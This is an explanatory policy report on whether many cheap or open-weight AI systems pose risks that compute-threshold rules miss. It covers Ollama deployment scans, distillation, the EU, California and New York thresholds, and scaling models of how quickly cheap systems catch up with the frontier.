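# Many Cheap AI Systems or a Few Frontier Models: How the Risks Differ

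## The two worlds being compared

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A handful of companies build them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Much policy on severe AI risk concerns these few models. Cheap systems are far more numerous. They include small chatbots that run on a laptop, programs that clone a voice or set a price, and older models that anyone can copy. The question is whether a world with many such systems carries risks and opportunities of its own, and whether rules on large training runs would miss them.

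A frontier chatbot usually runs in a data centre, and users receive only its answers. The company that runs the model can monitor traffic for signs of abuse, close an account, or withdraw the model. Ollama, by contrast, is a free program that lets people run language models on their own hardware, with no company between the user and the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey that The Hacker News (2026) reported in January 2026, found 175,108 Ollama installations in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning the internet.

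That figure leaves out every installation whose owner kept Ollama's default setting, which makes it private. On the other hand, 36% of the machines the scan did find turned up only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Roughly a third of all the machines were on home and telecom networks, and another third were with the largest cloud providers.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Its developers or others can then adapt it to many tasks. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to find those numbers, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to suit the model to a particular purpose. It usually takes a small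 fraction of the compute used in the original training.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, which is how *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where no one is monitoring. It also says these models have large research and commercial benefits, especially for those with few resources.

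Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". It can be cheap, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation spreads abilities that already exist and cannot by itself advance the frontier, so cheap systems built this way still depend on expensive frontier models.

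There is no agreed size limit for a "small model." *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) surveys models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and occasionally about 20 billion. A ceiling of about 30 billion covers both usages. At four bits per parameter, the compression level SentinelLABS found most often, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

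### What "many cheap systems" runs together

The comparison involves four quantities that can vary independently: how capable each system is, how many distinct models exist, how many copies are running, and how many people control them.

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of its frontier model, each working on its own task. It then has a thousand agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) but only one model. One organisation can stop them all, and any flaw in the model is present in every copy.

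The Ollama machines have no such common switch because they belong to many different owners, but they too run very few models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families by every measure SentinelLABS used, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. SentinelLABS describes this as a monoculture and warns that one fault in how a popular compressed format handles certain text could expose a large part of the machines at once. This is an example of correlated failure, in which several systems make the same error at the same time because they share data, design or ancestry. A thousand machines running small models may therefore offer much less variety than one would expect from their number.

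A model can also be open without being small. If a developer publishes a model with a trillion parameters, anyone can download it, alter it and pass it on, but at four bits per parameter the file takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than a laptop or a single consumer graphics card can hold in memory. Open models are not necessarily weak either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

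Different harms depend on different factors. What one person can do with one system depends mostly on how capable the system is. The volume of spam or fraud a group can produce depends more on how many copies it can run, and the chance of recalling a system depends more on how many people have its parameters. The weakness of each cheap system is therefore not enough to show that cheap systems are harmless, because the number of copies and the number of people with the parameters also matter.

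Compressed generalists also differ from specialists. A small chatbot does a little of everything that larger chatbots do, mostly less well. A model that predicts protein structures or sets a retailer's prices is built for one task, and may outdo any chatbot at it. A test of general ability is therefore a fair guide to the small chatbot's abilities but nearly worthless for judging the protein model. Low training compute is also a better sign of modest ability in a generalist than in a specialist.

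The line between general-purpose and specialised models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two models of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, from predicting how proteins interact to designing new peptides. But its glossary describes biological and chemical tools as specialised. Here, a specialised model means one built for one kind of task, so both models count as specialised.

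### How the question arose

The present form of the debate dates from 2023, when people drafting the first detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI had to decide which systems to exempt. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any effort above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote it, thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also feared that applying similar standards to less capable systems would reduce the attention paid to the dangerous ones.

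Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, drew the boundary in more detail. The 24 contributors came from universities, think-tanks and AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. They defined frontier AI by its danger: highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. (The term now more often refers only to the level of capability.)

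This definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. One of the paper's examples is a drug-discovery system that other researchers used to search for toxic molecules, and that produced over 40,000 candidates. Anderljung and colleagues argued that the builder of a dangerous narrow model generally intends or at least foresees the harm, so targeted rules and ordinary liability can deal with it. The dangers of a general model, however, may surprise its own developer.

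As one option, Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting all models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more. This would spare small and academic developers, whose models, they judged, would probably add "very little to overall risk". The paper's only evidence for that judgement is the general correlation between compute and ability.

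The same paper contains much of the case against the exemption. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on public websites. A group at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues also recognized that better algorithms would make models more capable for the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would exempt more dangerous models over time. They suggested that a formula might be used to lower the threshold. They also raised the open question of what would follow if millions of actors could build frontier models, and tentatively suggested putting more effort into regulating use and into protecting against dangerous uses rather than stopping them.

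Governments adopted the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and elsewhere. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Kembery (2024) then criticised the picture of AI behind the threshold, which he called "Big Compute". In this picture, ability comes from scale, which is so expensive that only a few well-known companies can afford it. These companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their parameters private, and they train in large data centres that are hard to hide. This makes regulation easier, because regulators have few firms to deal with, can estimate a model's ability before training begins, and can track the physical chips.

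Against it Kembery set a "Proliferation" picture, in which dangerous abilities spread to many actors by five pathways. Their initials, with "open-weight" supplying both the O and the W, spell SHADOW:

- Small models need so little compute that rules for frontier training runs do not apply to them and far more people can afford to build, run and fine-tune them.
- Hidden models escape a regulator's notice. They may fall below a reporting threshold, their developer may fail to report them properly, or they may sit in another country.
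- Augmented models gain abilities after training, through better prompting or fine-tuning. Kembery cites an estimate that such techniques can equal the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost.
- Decentralised processes train or run a model on hardware that is scattered among many owners.
- Open-weight models pass out of their developer's control on release.

In 2024 some of these pathways were much further along than others. Open-weight models already rivalled GPT-4 on a public ranking of chatbots, but decentralised training had barely begun. Akash, the marketplace for spare computing power that Kembery describes at most length, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Kembery presents his picture as a set of hypotheses about the future and accepts that there may be a limit to how far models can shrink.

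Another problem is that his definition of a small model includes only those that "demonstrate dangerous capabilities", and his opponents doubt that any cheap model does. The framework is more useful as a list of ways control could fail than as evidence that it is failing.

Kembery closes by contrasting the atomic bomb with AI proliferation, which he likens to climate change. The bomb was a centralised, expert and enormously expensive project, and a state either had the weapon or did not. With climate change, many self-interested actors make small contributions, the risk accumulates, and there is no single site to inspect. He also sees benefits in proliferation. Small models cost less to run and can keep data on the user's own device, and open ones let people outside the large companies study and adapt the technology.

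### Two claims to be tested

On the low-impact view, systems well below the frontier cannot add much to severe or catastrophic risk, because the worst harms require abilities that only the largest training runs produce. Most of what weaker systems offer was already available to anyone with a search engine and ordinary software. This view is compatible with weaker systems causing a lot of everyday harm, such as fraud. Some writers go further and see many bounded systems as a source of safety, as Eric Drexler did when he pictured advanced AI as a collection of services.

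The rival to the low-impact view has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to extra compute diminish so much that models on small budgets will approach the best. If they are right, the gap that the low-impact view relies on will close. The weaker form holds even if the gap remains. If danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a model two years behind the frontier will still reach that level, two years later. Defenders will have had better models in the meantime, which may raise the level at which danger begins, and much of the disagreement is about how far. The danger might also come less from any one system than from a diffuse ecosystem, in which many parties build and run AI systems with no single point of control.

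No one kind of evidence can decide between these claims. The text of a law shows which models it covers, but not whether the others are dangerous. Formal models can show what would have to be true for cheap systems to catch up. Capability measurements can estimate the delay in months, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The low-impact view is essentially a claim about uplift, meaning how much a system improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already had. Controlled tests with people are the most direct evidence on uplift. Laboratory demonstrations show that something can happen, but not how often it will. Only studies of interacting systems can find harms that no system would cause alone. Records of real use are the closest to what is in dispute but also the most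 lopsided, because a company that serves a frontier model can log what its users do, while a person who runs a small model at home need not leave any record.

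## What rules on large training runs cover and what they leave out

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on AI developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Such a threshold can miss a dangerous model that it was meant to cover if the developer made the model highly capable using methods that the official count leaves out. It can also miss dangerous models that lawmakers never set out to cover, such as voice-cloning programs. Better counting would help with the first problem but not the second, because voice cloning needs little computation.

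### The marks in law

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Mark, in operations | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | General-purpose models only |
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Published July 2025 | 10²³ | Must generate language, or images or video from text |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
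| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the government |

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

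Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a provider may rebut the presumption by showing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its parameters, training data and number of users. But a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler find it unclear what that means. The Commission might be able to designate a small model that is unusually capable or very widely used, but it would find it hard to designate an ordinary one.

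The Commission uses its lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to decide which models count as general-purpose. Providers of these models have lighter duties, chiefly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties. The guidelines exclude models that pass the threshold but do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

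California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much higher training-compute thresholds. Both cover foundation models and mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

The US order of October 2023 was the first government measure to use a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which also ended its separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. The EU, California and New York laws have no separate threshold for these models.

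### A small model by the numbers

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two figures: the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more as the training program works out how to correct it. Hence:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

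Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which are roughly the figures for Llama 3 8B, released by Meta in 2024:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. It is also seven times the Commission's lower threshold, so EU law applies to a model of this size but imposes only the lighter duties.

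An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter model, at the upper end of what counts as small here, would need about 56 trillion. A small model could therefore cross the threshold only after an exceptionally long training run.

Training costs differ just as much. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assumed cheap rented chips and left out the costs of staff and experiments. At the same rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $500,000 to train.

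Some more capable models also fall below the EU mark. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight "reasoning" model, meaning it writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the EU mark. The estimate appears in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

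Policymakers can set the compute threshold at different levels. MIRI's proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP, so the 8-billion-parameter example would need approval.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best available first test of whether a model deserves attention. Their central argument is that models trained with more compute tend to pose more risk. More computation tends to lower a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the training data or similar data. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and more people will rely on it. None of these relationships is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very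 crude proxy" for risk.

The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to establish. Companies plan large training runs in advance and can estimate the number of operations before a run starts, when there is no model yet to test. The number is also easy to calculate. A developer who uses fewer operations with the same methods will usually get a worse model, so there is little to gain by shrinking a run to avoid the rules. And because computation costs money, a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. Pistillo and colleagues give much the same reasons.

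Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could check the figures. So far this is mostly a possibility. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU and the US order relied on developers' own reports and had no independent technical way to check them.

Both papers recommend using the threshold only as a filter. A model above it should get a closer look, and the results should determine what precautions its developer must take. Other laws work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although a given platform may turn out to be harmless.

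If a filter of this kind catches a harmless model, later tests can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that it misses does not go on to those tests. For cheap systems, the missed dangerous model is the error that matters. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little computation could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

### How capable models can stay below the mark

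Distillation is the clearest case. It uses computation to train a teacher model, to generate training material with that model, and to train a student model on the material. Current policies typically count only the last, according to an article by Google DeepMind staff and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. One of the article's examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher.

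The EU counts more kinds of computation than most rules do. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. This usually makes only a modest difference. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI treats as an extreme case, generating synthetic data took computation equal to about a quarter of that used for pre-training. Adding that much would still leave a model at a fourteenth of the EU threshold far below it. The total excludes the far larger amount of computation used to train the model that generated the data.

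Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that developers who reuse existing models can reach comparable ability with as little as a tenth of the computation. They suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. The 8-billion-parameter example would still fall below it. Their broader suggestion is to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, however little computation the student itself took. A regulator would then need to know which model was the teacher, but Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only the student.

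The tenfold figure is uncertain. It is based partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, but a student that is ten times smaller does not necessarily perform as well as its teacher. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models saved 60% of the computation, a factor of two and a half. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

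Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because many developers may work on the same model one after another. The US order did not make clear whether their computation counted. Later laws have largely settled this. The EU adds up all the computation used to improve a model before deployment, and California includes fine-tuning and other material modifications. But fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

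Nobody could inspect every modified model, so regulators need a rule for when one counts as new. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed 15%, based on the extra compute needed for a detectable improvement. Loss varies by about 1% between training runs, so they look for a fall of 2%. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

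However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, and fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at one task while hardly changing its general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves give the example of Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on mathematics with less than 10% extra computation. If the worry is one dangerous skill, thresholds of 15% and a third are both too high to catch it.

Developers can also add a lot of ability with a little extra training computation, which barely raises the total that the rules count. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1, a reasoning model, from GPT-4o with under 10% more training computation. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model produce more text before answering. Epoch AI argues that the extra training computation would have made almost no difference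 if OpenAI had used it for ordinary training.

### More computation at the time of use

Inference scaling means letting a model work longer on each question. The thresholds in the table don't cover it because they count only training compute. If inference scaling could replace training without limit, a cheap model run for long enough would match a frontier model, and the thresholds would be mostly meaningless.

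Ruiloba Portilla tested this with public results from four benchmarks (standard tests) in science, mathematics, general expert knowledge and handling long documents. He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they produced during each test. In every half-year period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. The thresholds therefore still separate stronger models from weaker ones, though less clearly than before.

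Within those limits, models trained with less computation can make up for it by using more tokens to answer a question. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but his token counts give about 14-fold. The difference in computation is probably smaller, because each token tends to take less computation on a smaller model. Someone with one important question could well accept the extra computation, but a company with millions of customers might prefer to train a bigger model.

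The trade-off also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as gpt-oss-20b. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. Across the tests Ruiloba Portilla compared, extra tokens tended to help the larger model more than the smaller one on hard problems. This somewhat supports the low-impact view, since the worst harms presumably involve hard problems.

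His data are thin, though. Most of the training figures are estimates, the tests lean towards science and mathematics, and he did not study what happens when a user generates many answers and keeps the best. He is more worried about another use of inference scaling, in which a developer runs a model for a long time to produce high-quality worked solutions, trains a new model of similar size on them, and repeats the process. Falling prices make this easier. He estimates that the cost of running one standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although his estimates vary widely with the method. He could not tell from public data whether companies were already training models this way successfully.

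### Whether a fixed number can last

The most thorough criticism of the thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number. She doubts anyone could have justified the choice, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She adds that known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, grow with scale even in models far below either threshold.

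Hooker also notes that small models have improved rapidly. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023, scored well below the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Much of this evidence concerns parameters, whereas the laws are based on operations, and a small model that beats a larger one can have used more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the figure for Llama 3 8B. Falcon 180B, however, did use more computation than Llama 3 8B. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much, so better data and methods did make up for Llama 3 8B's smaller amount of computation. But Falcon 180B was already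 behind the best models of its own time, so the comparison does not show a small model matching the frontier.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. Soon afterwards, the AI policy newsletter Transformer replied in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that someone must still decide which systems to test. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities, it argued, would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly a waste of time. It acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, so any new danger would probably appear in them first.

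Hooker and Transformer agree more than their titles suggest. Both regard compute as a crude measure, and Transformer says thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as sexual images made without consent. The newsletter leaves open whether the threshold should fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Its defence of the threshold applies to the first appearance of an ability, and gives no reason to think the threshold will still be useful a few years later, when a cheaper model can do the same thing.

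The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. About 30 had done so by April 2025. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2028 forecast is 45 to 148 models. Kumar and Manning projected the total computation available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within their ranges.

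Kumar and Manning warn that these are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover. Some of the models will never reach the European market, and some may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a model may also come under the rules, and the database behind the forecast leaves out less prominent models.

A regulator faced with hundreds of models might raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler think that the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities implies a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add a steady number of models, about 15 a year. But a rising threshold leaves more models below it each year. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead, as Anderljung and colleagues recognised. A higher threshold suits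 a regulator who wants to watch for new dangers, but one who wants to know who has a given dangerous ability would need a lower threshold and would soon have far more models to watch.

### Models the thresholds were never meant to catch

Some systems stay below the thresholds even when their developers are not trying to avoid them. A voice-cloning program, a retailer's pricing software and a protein-design model each do one job. California and New York regulate foundation models, and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. A speech-transcription model would fall outside those EU rules even if a company trained it with 10²⁶ operations.

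The US order's threshold for biological models was the main attempt to extend compute thresholds to specialised models, and it ran into problems immediately. Developers had to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations to the government. Hooker notes that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used about six times that amount, and that several others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were more dangerous than earlier ones. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half the total and face the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations instead, which was a thousand times higher.

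Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation that general-purpose models need, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a large number of developers. Data quality also matters much more to what these tools can do. Researchers have not established a reliable link between computation and ability for them, so a regulator can learn little about a tool's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it.

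Specialised and small systems are still regulated in other ways. Regardless of training compute, the AI Act prohibits some practices, sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and requires people to disclose certain AI-generated content. Criminal law and liability for damage also apply. Heim and Koessler think most rules on AI should be of this kind, since much of the risk depends on how people use a system. These rules work best against an identifiable company with a product. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to personal, non-professional use, which leaves private misuse largely to the police and the courts.

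The rules also leave out combinations of models. Many commercial products pass a request through several models in turn, and others let a model use a search engine or run code. Hooker points out that such a system may be much more capable than any of its parts, and that the rules do not make clear whether to count the parts together. The number of copies also does not affect the count, since a thousand copies of one small model take no more training than one.

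## Models of whether cheap systems catch up with the frontier

A compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones only while expensive models can do things that cheap ones cannot. How long that lasts depends on how fast ability grows with computation and on who benefits when computation gets cheaper. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of both.

### The argument that the gap closes

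In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training compute. The "meek" developer spends the same amount on every later model, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year.

The argument starts from a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many training runs to relate a model's loss to its training compute:

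L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here L is the loss, C is the compute in FLOP, and A = 1070 and α = 0.155 are fitted constants. L₀ = 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. Because α is small, returns diminish steeply. To halve the removable part of the loss, a developer needs 2^(1/0.155), or about 88 times, as much compute.

Each dollar also buys more effective compute every year, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in hardware and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The frontier developer gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 14 a year.

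After t years, the difference between their losses is:

Gap(t) = A × [(g_h × g_alg)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_h × g_alg × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute both start with, and g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. L₀ is the same for both developers and cancels out. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, and the formula reduces to:

Gap(t) ≈ 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

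In other words, the meek developer removes about 19% of the remaining avoidable error each year, and the frontier developer about 34%.

| Years since the common start | Frontier developer's spending | Avoidable loss, meek | Avoidable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

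By year 10 the frontier developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its lead is less than half what it was in year 3. The frontier developer has almost no avoidable error left to remove, while the meek developer is still removing errors that the frontier developer removed years before.

The gap is widest when its rate of change is zero, which happens at:

t* = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i) ≈ 3.3 years

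Neither A nor C₀ appears in this formula, so for any budget, the gap peaks 3.3 years after that budget was enough for a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues date the $1,000 model to 2017. They put the peak for models with 7 billion parameters, which were state of the art around 2023, at about 2027. So even on this theory, the gap between the frontier and the small models people now run at home is only now near its widest. The date is also sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the formula gives a peak after about nine years, which the paper rounds to ten.

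Even a small difference in loss can matter. A gap of 0.20 means that the frontier model gives the correct next token a probability about 22% higher on average, and a gap of 0.09 means about 9% higher. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model was better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens in year 3 and about 30 in year 10, which is only a sentence or two, though a human reader would need more. When they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap again rises and then falls. It lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

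Most people do not train models, so Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user with a fixed budget for running one. Based on falling prices, they assume that this user can run a model effectively nine times larger each year. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so this corresponds to about 81 times more training compute each year, well above the frontier's yearly factor of 14. The user can soon run the best model available, but nothing better. A developer has to train that model first, and loses control of it only if it publishes the parameters.

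Gundlach and colleagues call their check against real models inconclusive. Models in a fixed price range seemed to be catching up with the best models, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be holding steady or widening.

### Why the measure matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) shows that whether the gap between cheap systems and the frontier closes depends on how one measures ability. This is an important qualification to the first paper, whose three authors all worked on the new one.

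They consider any measure P that changes smoothly and never falls as compute increases, and two developers who start with the same effective compute, C₀. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year, and the other's by a larger factor, b. P is "meek" if the gap between them after t years, P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀), shrinks to zero over time for every such a and b, and "mighty" if it does not.

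Their first theorem is that any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising towards that limit, so the gap between them must shrink towards zero. The same is true of loss, which has a lower limit.

A measure without a ceiling needs a stricter test. Provided its growth is regular enough, it is meek if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

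Log log C is the logarithm of compute taken twice. The first logarithm turns the two exponential growth paths into straight lines, whose ratio settles at a constant. The second turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, about 0.66 with the growth factors used above. A measure equal to log log C would therefore leave a permanent gap. The gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than log log C and widens if it grows faster.

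Very few useful measures could grow more slowly than log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.24 when compute rises ten-billion-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP. So in practice, the main question about a measure is whether it has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

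Their main example is two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the code after every few hours of work and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch, so accuracy can't rise above 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit. The two can use the same agents and still disagree about whether a frontier model is worth its price.

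To see why, suppose a task consists of separate steps, and a model fails each step with a small, fixed probability. The table compares a cheap model with a frontier model that makes a tenth as many errors, before and after both models' error rates fall tenfold.

| | Error per step (cheap, frontier) | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1%, 0.1% | 90% and 99% | 69 and 693 steps |
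| After | 0.1%, 0.01% | 99% and 99.9% | 693 and 6,931 steps |

The frontier model's advantage has shrunk from nine percentage points to one for the first engineer, but it has grown from about 620 steps to more than 6,200 for the second.

In chess, too, the value of a stronger program depends on the opponent. Any budget smartphone can now run a program that beats the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger one. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one may still benefit from every further improvement.

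### Which harms have a ceiling

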